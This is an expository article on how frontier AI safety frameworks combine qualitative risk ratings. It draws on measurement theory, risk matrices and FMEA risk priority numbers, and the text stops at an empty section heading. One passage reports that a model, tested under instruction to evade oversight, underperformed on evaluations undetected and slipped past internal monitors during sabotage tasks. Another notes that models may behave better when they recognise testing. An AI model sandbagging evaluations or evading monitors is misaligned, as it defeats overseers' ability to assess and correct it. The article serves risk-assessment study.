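# Combining qualitative risk ratings in frontier AI safety frameworks: scales, products and veto rules

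## Risk ratings in frontier AI safety frameworks and why they must be combined

A frontier AI safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. These frameworks usually cover biological and chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research or escape human control.

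Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first frontier AI safety framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. The practice was voluntary at first but now has some legal backing. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to defining measurable tiers for each major risk.

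METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve contain safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability. Eleven cover theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nine contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. The decision to deploy a model depends on whether it has crossed a threshold, but also on how good the safeguards are, how the model behaves and how well the company protects it, so somebody has to combine these judgements.

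### What assessors rate

No single test can show whether a model is safe enough to deploy, so developers break the question into factors. Assessors rate each factor separately by giving it a level, in words or numbers. The five recurring kinds of factor are dangerous capability, safeguards, the model's own tendencies, security and governance.

Dangerous capability is what a model could help someone do, or could do by itself, if nothing held it back. Microsoft uses four levels for it: low, medium, high and critical. METR reproduces the definitions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

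- **Low:** the model offers nothing on such attacks that is not already public.
- **Medium:** it gives some help to an expert with doctoral training who wants to develop a known weapon.
- **High:** it gives meaningful help to such an expert with a novel weapon, or to someone with a general scientific education with a known one.
- **Critical:** it gives meaningful help to an expert with a highly dangerous novel weapon, or makes a known one much easier for a low-skilled person.

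Each of these words already combines two variables, who gets the help and how new the weapon is, so Microsoft's staff had to decide which combinations count as equally bad before anyone rated a model. OpenAI uses two levels, "High" for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for those that bring a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

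Safeguards are meant to keep a capability from leading to harm, and include training a model to refuse, automatic filters on conversations, checks on users and monitoring. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse that meet a "High standard" before it releases a model with High biological capability, so "High" refers to danger in one column of its table and protection in another. Anyone who combines ratings has to keep track of whether a higher rating on each scale means more risk or less.

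A model's tendencies, which the frameworks usually call propensities, matter even when no user wants harm, because a model might deceive its developers, exceed its instructions or sabotage a task. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to reporting on its systems' propensities as well as their capabilities. Security mostly means preventing theft of model weights. Governance covers who decides on a release, who checks the decision and who can object to it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight.

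Some ratings describe a model before safeguards and others describe what is left after them. The risk left after safeguards is the residual risk, and the same word can mean quite different things on the two sides of that line. Microsoft's "low" is a statement about what a model can do. When Anthropic rated four catastrophic risks in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, "low" referred to the chance of catastrophe with the company's protections in place. The ratings were:

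| Risk | Anthropic's overall assessment, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

The two weapons rows show how much safeguards can change a rating. Anthropic found that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, had high levels of biological and chemical knowledge, and it protected the model with filters, vetting of exempted users and a search for ways around the filters. It rated the remaining risk from known weapons very low. It judged that the model was not yet capable enough to help with novel weapons, but it rated that risk higher, with capability monitoring as the only current mitigation listed. On capability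 alone, known weapons would probably have ranked as the greater risk.

Here good safeguards made up for worrying knowledge. This is called compensation: a good rating on one factor offsets a bad rating on another. Methods of combining ratings differ mainly in how much compensation they allow. Any such method is an aggregation rule, which turns several ratings into one rating or one decision. The rule can be a formula or an unwritten habit of judgement.

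OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports mixed findings for its model GPT-6 Astra. Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It was harder than its predecessor to trick into misbehaving, and in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it drew roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. But it was also harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade oversight, it could underperform on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model in September 2026. The overview contains no formula for how far better alignment makes up for weaker monitoring, so weighing the findings rested on judgement.

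### Three tasks that go by the name of overall risk

"Overall risk" can mean the combined components of one risk, the combined risks of one model, or a grade for a developer as a whole. Each of these has different inputs, and errors in each have different consequences.

The components of a single risk are steps towards one harm or evidence about it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives an unusually explicit example. It rates severe misalignment that runs through a model's behaviour without the company's knowledge as "very unlikely", and supports this with four other ratings. Such misalignment is "unlikely" given experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" given experiments with deliberately bad training, "somewhat unlikely" to have been produced by the training actually used, and "unlikely" given the company's alignment tests.

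The conclusion is stronger than any of the four lines of evidence supporting it. This can be sound reasoning, because independent pieces of evidence reinforce each other, just as negative results from two different medical tests are more reassuring than one. The reasoning fails to the extent that the pieces share a flaw. If models recognise when they are being tested and behave better as a result, several reassuring findings could be wrong together. Anthropic lists the possibility that such awareness is more common than it believes as a limitation of the assessment. Readers who see only the words "very unlikely" cannot tell how much that conclusion depends on treating the four lines of evidence as independent.

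Ratings for several risks of one model cannot be combined by following a chain of cause and effect, because the risks end in different harms. A model can pose a high risk in cybersecurity and a low risk in biology, and someone deciding whether to release it needs to judge the two together. The February report makes a combined judgment of this kind, although it covers Anthropic's activities as a whole and not one model. After giving the four ratings in the table above, Anthropic concluded that risks were low for each of its priority threats and that, with this in mind, its development and deployment to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test", which weighed the risks together against the expected benefits of the company's work.

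Such risks are often not independent. Sabotage is on Anthropic's list mainly because it would make other catastrophes more likely. In the report's example, a 50% proportional increase in the likelihood of those catastrophes would carry about half as much expected harm as the catastrophes themselves. Because the harm from sabotage would occur through risks listed in other rows of the table, adding the rows together risks counting some of it twice. A bad cybersecurity rating can also make a good biology rating less trustworthy. According to OpenAI, a model with strong cyber skills that can also act alone for long periods might get past the company's technical restrictions and monitoring, which would weaken the company's ability to track and mitigate every other risk.

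*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers on their company practices, not on any particular model. It scores them criterion by criterion, and one criterion is whether the company defines its tolerance for every risk, at least in words. Governance is one of the rated dimensions and covers responsibilities for decisions, internal oversight, transparency, culture and auditing. The scores were low, which the paper attributes to the field being young compared with industries that have practised risk management for decades.

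This kind of grade is useful to a regulator or an investor who wants to know which companies take safety seriously. It is a poor guide to the risk of a particular release, because a careful company can still produce a dangerous model and a careless one can release a harmless model. Governance is hard to classify as a property of either the company or the model, since it belongs to the company but affects how each model is tested and released.

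### Accepting and rejecting risks one at a time

Developers' frameworks offer the least guidance on how to combine several risks of one model. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management for unresolved questions. They found that, under their frameworks, developers mostly accept or reject each risk separately, often with no method, or only an implicit one, for combining the results. They also consider it unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

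Older fields have methods for combining risks. Ziosi and colleagues mention weighted sums, in which the most relevant hazards count for more, and techniques that model how risks depend on each other. They also describe an official principle, "globally at least equivalent", that allows compensation between risks. Under this principle, an organisation may accept a change that makes one risk worse if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere.

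It is doubtful that any of this carries over to frontier AI, for reasons given in the paper. The harms include money lost to cyberattacks, deaths from weapons, erosion of public trust and violations of rights, which differ in kind, and some are much easier to measure than others. Combining them also loses information. The inputs have no fixed format either, because the EU Code accepts a risk estimate as a word such as "moderate" or "critical", a pairing such as "unlikely" with "high impact", or a range of percentages and euros. The paper classifies the problem as a poor fit between frontier AI and traditional risk management, and by design it proposes no solution.

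A developer that promises to hold a model back until it has dealt with each serious risk has, in effect, decided that one unacceptable risk is enough to stop a release. Several companies have made promises of roughly this form, though their exact terms differ a good deal. However, checking each risk separately cannot catch a model that narrowly passes every check. Suppose a company tolerates a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe from each of four independent causes, and a model sits exactly at the limit on all of them. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then 1 − 0.99⁴, or just under 4%, which is nearly four times what the company would accept from any single cause. Nobody can do this calculation with ratings in words, because four ratings of "low" have no agreed total.

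Checking risks one at a time also rules out the argument, which many people find reasonable, that a plan with one weak point can still be the better plan overall.

### Two deployment plans

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a developer has two plans for deploying an AI model and rates each on four factors from 1 to 4, where 4 is safest. Capability margin is the distance between the model's dangerous abilities and the nearest capability threshold. Misuse safeguards are the protections against harmful users. Alignment evidence is the strength of the case that the model will not cause harm of its own accord. Governance is the quality of the arrangements for deciding on and overseeing the release.

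| Factor | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability margin | 4 | 3 |
| Misuse safeguards | 4 | 3 |
| Alignment evidence | 4 | 3 |
| Governance | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | 13 | 11 |
| Product | 64 | 54 |
| Worst rating | 1 | 2 |

Plan A wins if the developer adds the ratings and wins again if it multiplies them. Plan B wins if the developer looks at the worst rating. (Whether anyone may add or multiply numbers like these depends on what sort of scale they come from.)

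The governance row could mean, for example, that under Plan A the team that built the model also approves its release, and nobody can overrule it. Under Plan B, a safety committee would review the release but could only advise. A supporter of Plan A can point out that weak governance injures nobody by itself, and that Plan A has the top rating on every measure that directly protects potential victims. A supporter of Plan B can reply that Plan A's three 4s came from an organisation where nobody could challenge them.

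The two supporters may agree on all eight ratings and still disagree about which plan the developer should deploy, because they differ on how far good ratings elsewhere can make up for a 1 on governance. A third person might reject both plans, believing that a 2 is not good enough either.

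## Which arithmetic a rating scale allows

Plan A's ratings add up to 13 and Plan B's to 11. Whether these totals describe anything about the plans depends on what the ratings record. An assessor who rates safeguards 4 means at least that they are safer than safeguards rated 3, but may not mean that the step from 1 to 2 is as big as the step from 3 to 4, or that a 4 is four times as safe as a 1. Measurement theory studies how numbers can represent things and which calculations with those numbers make sense.

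### Four types of scale

The usual classification of scales grew out of an argument about loudness. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation could be measured. Its 19 members still disagreed in their final report in 1940. One member argued that a law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus was meaningless until someone explained what adding sensations meant.

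Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, argued that the committee's disagreement was really about the meaning of "measurement". Stevens, a Harvard psychologist, had helped devise the loudness scale in dispute. He counted any assignment of numerals to things by a rule as measurement, and sorted scales by how freely one can replace their numbers with others without losing the information recorded.

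| Scale | What the numbers record | Permitted relabelling | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which things are the same and which differ | Any that keeps different things different | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Order as well | Any that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Equal differences as well | Multiply by a positive constant and add any constant | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
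| Ratio | Equal ratios as well, with a true zero | Multiply by a positive constant | Length, weight |

Stevens judged a statistic by whether it survives every relabelling that its scale permits. The median suits ordinal data because the middle member of a group stays in the middle after any change that keeps the order. The mean needs at least an interval scale. Psychologists routinely computed means of ordinal data anyway, often with fruitful results, and Stevens did not want to outlaw the practice. He warned only that such means are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

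The test later became a formal definition, which goes back to Patrick Suppes (1959) and to Suppes and Zinnes (1963). *Foundations of Measurement* (Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky, 1971) sets out the theory behind it. *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025) uses a version in which a statement is meaningful if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permitted relabelling of its scales. The statement "80 degrees is twice 40 degrees" fails this test. It holds for the numbers in Fahrenheit, but the same temperatures in Celsius are 26.67 and 4.44, and the first is six times the second.

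A meaningful statement can still be false. Roberts (2009), in *Measurement of Pollution*, gives the example of a man who says he weighs 1,000 times as much as the Statue of Liberty. His claim is false in both pounds and kilograms, and it is meaningful because changing the unit doesn't change whether it is true.

The scales in AI frameworks look ordinal. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes the numbered AI Safety Levels in the first version of Anthropic's policy as an ordinal representation of the underlying catastrophic risk. Microsoft's definitions of its four capability levels likewise put "critical" above "high" and "high" above "medium". They do not indicate how much worse each level is than the one below, and numbering the levels 1 to 4 would not add that information.

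### Relabelling the two plans

Suppose the levels in the running example are ordinal and all four factors share them. Another employee might have numbered the levels 1, 5, 6 and 7 from worst to best. The order would be the same, and no assessor would have to change a judgement. Plan A's ratings of 4, 4, 4 and 1 would become 7, 7, 7 and 1. Plan B's ratings of 3, 3, 3 and 2 would become 6, 6, 6 and 5. A third employee might have started the numbering at 0.

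| | Labels 1, 2, 3, 4 | Labels 1, 5, 6, 7 | Labels 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A leads, 13 to 11 | B leads, 23 to 22 | A leads, 9 to 7 |
| Product | A leads, 64 to 54 | B leads, 1,080 to 343 | B leads, 8 to 0 |
| Worst rating | B leads, 2 to 1 | B leads, 5 to 1 | B leads, 1 to 0 |
| Median | A leads, 4 to 3 | A leads, 7 to 6 | A leads, 3 to 2 |

(With four ratings the median lies between the second and the third. In both plans those two are equal, so nobody has to average them.)

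With the labels 1, 5, 6 and 7, Plan B ranks first by both sum and product. If a company adds or multiplies its ratings, the plan it deploys would therefore depend on which numbers the form's designer chose. Numbering from 0 keeps the steps equal, which preserves the ranking by sums but can change the ranking by products.

A little algebra shows where the reversal comes from. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the labels of the four levels from worst to best. Plan A's sum is 3*d* + *a* and Plan B's is 3*c* + *b*, so Plan A leads exactly when

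3(*d* − *c*) > *b* − *a*.

Plan A leads if the step between the bottom two levels is less than three times the step between the top two. The bottom step is 1 with the original labels and 4 with the second set, while three times the top step is 3 in both cases, so Plan A leads with the original labels and Plan B leads with the second set. For products, Plan A leads when (*d*/*c*)³ > *b*/*a*. With the original labels, the left side is about 2.37 and the right side is 2, so Plan A leads narrowly. Changing the label of the second level from 2 to 2.4 would put Plan B ahead.

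So anyone who adds the ratings assumes something about the spacing of the levels, whether or not anyone has argued for it. Roberts shows the same effect with two groups of machines that experts have rated for loudness from 1 to 5. One group scores 5, 3 and 1, for a mean of 3, and the other scores 4, 4 and 2, for a mean of 3.33. If the five levels are relabeled 30, 40, 65, 75 and 100, the means become 65 and 63.33, and the first group is now louder on average.

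Roberts acknowledges the reply that equal spacing is part of what people mean by a five-point scale. If so, the scale is not ordinal and the example does not apply. An AI developer could make the same reply, but would then have to explain in what respect the step from "medium" to "high" equals the step from "high" to "critical". Microsoft's levels mix two variables, so it is hard to see what single measure could be used to compare the steps.

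Some comparisons of sums do not depend on the spacing between labels. If one plan is at least as good as another on every factor and better on one, its sum is higher under any labels that keep the order. When the factors share a scale, the same rule works if each plan's ratings are sorted from worst to best and compared place by place. Plan A's sorted ratings are 1, 4, 4, 4 and Plan B's are 2, 3, 3, 3. Plan B is better in the first place and Plan A in the other three, so the spacing determines which sum is higher.

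Order-preserving relabelling of a shared scale doesn't change how the minimum or the median ranks the two plans, yet these rules rank them in opposite orders. Measurement theory can therefore show that a rule requires more information than the ratings contain, but not which of the remaining rules a developer should use.

### Rules that survive on one shared scale

Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, collect the theorems on which rules survive. The first concerns factors that all share one ordinal scale, and its conditions are as follows:

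- The overall rating is on the same scale as the separate ratings, so relabelling the ratings relabels the result in the same way.
- A rating can be any number in an interval without endpoints.
- Improving one factor never lowers the overall rating.

The only rules that meet these conditions are combinations of "the smaller of" and "the larger of". Replacing the third condition with continuity gives the same rules, where continuity means that small changes in the ratings never make the result jump. Ovchinnikov had proved the continuous version earlier, for a wider class of ordered scales.

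Most of the proof comes from considering what happens when the scale is relabelled. Suppose a rule combined the ratings 1 and 4 into 2.5. A relabelling could leave 1 and 4 unchanged but turn 2.5 into 3. The rule would still return 2.5, because its inputs are the same, but the relabelled answer should be 3. To avoid this contradiction, the overall rating must always equal one of the input ratings. The choice of input can depend only on how the factors rank against each other, because any two sets of ratings with the same ranking are relabellings of each other. The third condition then excludes everything except minima and maxima.

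That condition excludes some odd rules, such as taking the most common rating and settling ties at the lowest tied level. This rule is also unaffected by relabelling. It gives 3, 3 and 1 an overall rating of 3. If one of the 3s then improves to a 4, all three ratings tie and the overall rating falls to 1.

If a rule must also treat all factors alike, it has to select a rating by its rank, such as the worst, the second worst or the best. The median is one of these when the number of factors is odd. Rules that treat factors differently can take other forms. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) gives the example of taking the better of two ratings and then the worse of that result and a third. A developer could similarly take the better of capability margin and misuse safeguards, and then the worst of that result, alignment evidence and governance. Strong safeguards would then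 make up for a dangerous capability, though no factor could make up for poor governance. Plan A would get a 1 and Plan B a 2.

Ordinal ratings therefore allow some compensation, but not compensation by degrees, in which slightly better safeguards make up for slightly worse governance. Each remaining rule can be written as a list of groups of factors. The overall rating reaches a given level if every factor in at least one group reaches that level. For the minimum, the only group contains all the factors. For the median of five factors, the groups are all the possible sets of three. With four factors, there are 166 such rules, and four of them treat all factors alike.

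The theorem applies to rules that have to work on every ordinal scale, however many levels it has. A developer with a single fixed scale can instead write out a table that gives the outcome for each combination of levels. Marichal and Mesiar point out that this allows many more rules. For two factors, only four rules work on every scale: follow the first factor, follow the second, take the smaller or take the larger. If each factor has four levels, there are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible tables.

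A table that refers to the levels by their definitions has no relabelling problem, because nobody calculates with the labels. A risk matrix is such a table for two factors, unless its cells come from multiplying the labels. But such tables require a lot of judgement. Four factors with four levels each make 256 combinations, and somebody has to defend the outcome for each.

### When each factor has its own scale

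Everything so far rests on the substantial assumption that a 2 for safeguards and a 2 for governance are the same level. An assessor can rank an advisory safety committee above no committee, and tested filters above untested ones, without having a view on whether an advisory committee is better than untested filters.

Suppose the developer numbers its governance levels from 5 to 8 and leaves the other three scales alone. Plan A's ratings are now 4, 4, 4 and 5, and Plan B's are 3, 3, 3 and 6. The minimum rule now favours Plan A, because its worst rating is 4 and Plan B's is 3. The governance levels keep their order, and only their position relative to the other scales has changed.

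The minimum rule therefore requires comparing levels across factors. Plan B ranks higher exactly when level 1 in governance is worse than level 3 on each of the other factors. Somebody has to judge and defend, for example, whether a team that approves its own releases is worse than safeguards with some moderate weakness. The shared labels 1 to 4 make this judgment look like a fact about the scale.

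If each factor has its own ordinal scale and the developer may relabel each scale independently, relabeling leaves a rule's rankings unchanged only if the rule follows a single factor or gives every plan the same result. Kim proved this in 1990 for continuous rules. Marichal and Mesiar give a version that doesn't require continuity, again for ratings in an interval without endpoints. They call following one factor "dictatorial" aggregation. A rule that treats several factors alike cannot follow only one of them, so it has to give every plan the same result and is useless for comparing plans.

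A developer that wants to use the minimum rule therefore has to give the levels a common meaning across factors. It could tie each level to a response, for example by defining a 1 on any factor as bad enough to rule out all deployment and a 2 as good enough only for a small trial. A 2 in governance would then match a 2 in safeguards because the developer had decided to respond to both in the same way. The developer could also define the levels by the estimated chance that a failure of that factor leads to severe harm, although a developer that can estimate those chances may not need the levels.

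A veto rule, under which a rating below a set level on any one factor blocks deployment, requires less of a rating scale. The developer describes the lowest acceptable level for each factor in words, so changing the numbers assigned to the levels doesn't change the threshold. The developer doesn't have to compare whole scales, but setting the thresholds still involves comparing factors, because it fixes the point on each at which the developer considers the plan unacceptable.

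### Why products suit separate units and sums do not

Multiplication makes sense for quantities on ratio scales. Suppose a developer expects one deployment to lead to ten successful cyberattacks a year with average damage of $3 million, and another to lead to four with average damage of $8 million. The products are $30 million and $32 million a year, so the second deployment is worse. Counting the damage in thousands of dollars multiplies both products by 1,000, and counting attacks per month divides both by 12, but neither changes the ranking.

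Adding the two numbers gives 13 for the first deployment and 12 for the second, so the first looks worse. Measuring damage in thousands of dollars changes the sums to 3,010 and 8,004, which makes the second look worse. The sum depends on the choice of unit because attacks and dollars have no unit in common. Roberts compares this kind of sum to averaging a person's weight and height.

For ratings on separate ratio scales, Roberts recommends the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* ratings and ranks plans in the same order as the product. He used it in the early 1970s in a study of air pollution and energy use in San Diego. A panel of experts rated the importance of variables such as the number of bus trips, giving the most important variable 100 and a variable half as important 50. The experts might have used different units, but this would not change the ranking given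 by the geometric mean.

The mathematics supports this preference fairly generally. Aczél and Roberts (1989), in *On the possible merging functions*, studied which functions can merge several numerical judgements under various assumptions about their scales. In many cases only the arithmetic mean met the conditions, and in even more only the geometric mean did. For separate ratio scales, Marichal and Mesiar report that every continuous rule whose result is also on a ratio scale has the form

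*F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *a* · *x*₁^*c*₁ · … · *x*ₙ^*c*ₙ,

where *a* is a positive constant and the powers *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are fixed numbers. *Determining merged relative scores* contains a closely related result for rankings: a continuous rule's rankings survive separate changes of unit only if the rule is a steadily rising or falling function of such a product.

The theorem does not fix the powers. Body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height, is a product of this form with powers 1 and −2. In the cyberattack example, both powers are 1 because of how the harm happens, not because of measurement theory. The damage in a year is the number of attacks times the average damage per attack.

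Plan A's 64 and Plan B's 54 have no such backing. Comparing them would make sense only if a governance rating of 2 stood for twice as much of some quantity as a rating of 1, and that quantity had a true zero. The other factors would have to meet the same standard, though each could have its own unit.

Quantities need a common unit before they can be added, but even then the sum may be a poor guide to harm. Studies in the early 1970s added up the weights of different air pollutants and found that carbon monoxide made up more than half of the total. That finding is meaningful because the weights were all in the same unit, but carbon monoxide is much less harmful than the same weight of nitrogen oxides. US standards of the time, based on health effects over 24 hours, set tolerance levels of 7,800 units for carbon monoxide and 330 for nitrogen dioxide. When researchers divided the amount of each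 pollutant by its tolerance level before adding, carbon monoxide fell to just over 2% of the total, according to Roberts.

The corrected index has its own weaknesses, which matter to anyone adding up risks. It counts five pollutants at 20% of their harmful levels as equally severe as one pollutant at 100%, although the single pollutant is known to do damage and the five may not. It also ignores interactions, such as sulphur dioxide doing more harm when there are particles in the air. Roberts and colleagues therefore treat meaningfulness as necessary but not sufficient. They judge conclusions from the simple sum of weights to be meaningful but useless for making policy.

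### The case against scale types

Many statisticians have rejected Stevens's rules. The most famous attack on them, *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953), is a humorous story about a retired professor who sells shirt numbers to college football teams from a vending machine. The first-year team buys 1,600 of them and complains that they are too low. The numbers only identify players, so Stevens's rules forbid averaging them, but a statistician does it anyway. The machine's numbers have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, while the team's have a mean of 50.3. The probability of so large a gap in a random sample of that size is below 1%, whatever the shape of the distribution, so someone has probably tampered with the machine. The professor protests that these are not even ordinal numbers, and the statistician replies that this makes no difference to the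 calculation.

Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, reply that the statistician's conclusion is about the machine, not the players. The mean measures how strongly the machine is biased towards low numbers, and they show that this bias meets the conditions for an interval scale. On their reading, the story illustrates Stevens's rules instead of refuting them. They also note that Lord partly conceded the point a year later, when he wrote that anyone who wants a conclusion about an ordinal property to hold whatever scale is chosen should use methods that rely only on order.

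The team in Lord's story cared about the size of their shirt numbers, so renumbering the shirts would have changed their complaint as well as the mean. People whom an AI model might harm have no such interest in whether a form shows a 4 or a 7.

Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that scale type depends on the question and on what else the analyst knows, rather than being a fixed property of the data. In their example, guests at a reception received raffle tickets numbered in order of arrival, and the winning ticket was 126. One guest correctly used that number in two ways. She checked whether it matched her own, which treats it only as a label, and then remarked that there did not seem to be 126 people in the room, which treats it as a count.

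They also cite the statistician John Tukey, who objected to treating every imperfect interval scale as merely ordinal. If a scale's steps are only slightly uneven, analysts who use only the order discard much of the information in the ratings. In practice, analysts who broke Stevens's rules have often reached useful conclusions, and simple weighted sums have a good record in prediction.

Part of this applies to deployment decisions. Assessors may well know more than the order of the levels, and adding the ratings does not require perfectly equal steps. On a shared scale, Plan A keeps its lead unless the step from 1 to 2 is at least three times the step from 3 to 4. A company with good reason to think its levels are roughly evenly spaced could therefore defend the ranking.

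The appeal to experience applies less well to risk ratings. In Lord's story, the professor checks the statistician's conclusion by drawing over a billion samples. A developer has only a handful of ratings and one decision, and severe harms are too rare for repeated trials to show whether its scoring works. Velleman and Wilkinson themselves say that after reaching a conclusion, an analyst should check whether the data can reasonably support the type of scale the conclusion requires, and they call it irresponsible to do less.

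For the two plans, that check means comparing three improvements with one loss. Moving from Plan B to Plan A raises capability margin, misuse safeguards and alignment evidence from 3 to 4 each, but lowers governance from 2 to 1 because the advisory safety committee is lost. If the assessors can say why the improvements outweigh that loss, they have a reason to choose Plan A. The total of 13 neither adds to that reason nor provides one if they have none.

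## Multiplying ratings: risk matrices and risk priority numbers

Engineers have multiplied risk ratings for decades, although multiplying ratings requires stronger assumptions about their scale than adding them does. The practice is modeled on a sound calculation, which multiplies the probability of a harm by its size to get the expected harm. If an accident has a 2% chance of happening this year and would cost $50 million, the expected harm is 0.02 × $50 million, or $1 million.

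For a new technology, assessors often have no numerical estimate of how likely an accident is or how severe it would be. They may still feel able to call an accident "unlikely" and its consequences "major", and a risk matrix lets them combine those two ratings.

### How level numbers took the place of quantities

To build a risk matrix, an organisation divides likelihood into a few levels, such as five from "rare" to "almost certain", and does the same for severity. The levels form the rows and columns of a grid, and each cell gets a priority such as low, medium or high, often shown in green, yellow or red. The priorities can be assigned by judgement, but a common shortcut is to number the levels and multiply the two numbers, so that a risk with likelihood 4 and severity 3 scores 12. Although this resembles the formula for expected harm, the 12 does not measure an amount of anything.

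The risk priority number extends the shortcut to three factors. It comes from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways a product or process could fail. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, traces the method to 1949 and a US military standard, and credits Ford with bringing it to the car industry in the 1970s. Engineers rate each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales:

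- **Severity:** how bad the effect would be, where 10 can mean danger to a person without warning.
- **Occurrence:** how often the cause of the failure arises.
- **Detection:** how likely existing checks are to miss the failure, where 10 means they would probably miss it.

The risk priority number is severity × occurrence × detection, and ranges from 1 to 1,000. One analysis can contain hundreds of failures. Engineers usually start with the highest numbers and work down until they run out of time or money, although some customers insist on action above a fixed threshold.

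This product would also be sound with real quantities. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 faulty parts a year, inspectors miss 5% of them, and each missed part does $2,000 of damage. The expected damage is 1,000 × 0.05 × $2,000, or $100,000 a year. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects to counting detection at all, asking whether a hazard is less severe just because someone can detect it. It isn't, but detection does reduce the expected harm if it stops the faulty part from reaching a customer. The problem is that risk priority numbers multiply ranks from 1 to 10 instead of the quantities themselves.

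The steps between those ranks can be very uneven. In one traditional occurrence table, a 2 stands for one failure in 150,000, a 4 for one in 2,000 and an 8 for one in 8. Going from 2 to 4 makes the failure 75 times as frequent, and going from 4 to 8 makes it 250 times as frequent, but each change doubles the risk priority number.

The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which compares ways of checking radiotherapy plans for individual patients, multiplies the severity, occurrence and detection ratings in the usual way. It describes the occurrence and detection scales as highly non-linear and mentions an exponential formula as an alternative, but keeps the product "for consistency and convenience".

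Multiplying also produces an uneven scale. The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings yield only 120 different products, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest, and as many as 24 combinations can share the same product. The highest product is 1,000 (10 × 10 × 10) and the next is 900 (10 × 10 × 9). Of the 1,000 combinations, 862 score below 360, which is only 36% of the maximum.

### When each level means ten times more

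Risk scales often have to cover a range from a few thousand dollars of damage to billions, so designers commonly make each level a multiple of the one before. Suppose each level of likelihood or severity is ten times the last. Likelihood 1 is a yearly chance of one in a million, and severity 1 is $1 million of damage.

| | First risk | Second risk |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood level | 5 | 2 |
| Severity level | 1 | 3 |
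| Chance per year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Damage | $1 million | $100 million |
| Expected harm per year | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Product of the levels | 5 | 6 |
| Sum of the levels | 6 | 5 |

The first risk has ten times the expected harm of the second, but the product ranks it lower. The sum gets the order right. If likelihood level *L* stands for a probability of *p* × 10^*L*, and severity level *M* for damage of *s* × 10^*M*, then

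expected harm = *p* × *s* × 10^(*L* + *M*).

The constants *p* and *s* are the same for every risk, so only *L* + *M* affects the ranking. The levels are logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. Adding attacks to dollars made no sense because the result depended on the units. Here, changing the currency adds the same constant to every severity level, which does not change the ranking.

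A plain sum works only if both scales grow by the same factor with each level. If severity grew tenfold per level and likelihood only doubled, one step in severity would equal about 3.3 steps in likelihood, so a plain sum would underweight severity.

Car makers already use an additive method of this kind in the safety standard ISO 26262. Engineers rate a hazard's severity, how often people are exposed to it and how well a driver could control it. All three scales are roughly logarithmic, and the ranks are added. A sum of up to 6 calls for ordinary quality management, and sums of 7 to 10 lead to four increasingly strict safety levels, A to D. Using the right arithmetic doesn't settle disputes about the ratings themselves, which Krisper, who works in automotive safety, finds are still open to argument. Exposure can mean how often a situation occurs or how much of the driving time it takes up,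 and the choice can change the rating. A drop of one point can move a product from level D to level C, which by Krisper's account halves the development effort.

Adding and multiplying ratings can rank risks differently. For the two risks in the table above, the sum puts one first and the product puts the other first. Some practitioners nevertheless think the choice makes no difference. In *What's right with risk matrices?*, Talbot (2017) presents a five-by-five matrix whose cells contain sums from 2 to 10, and says that multiplying would give the same functional results for setting priorities.

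### When a scale starts at zero

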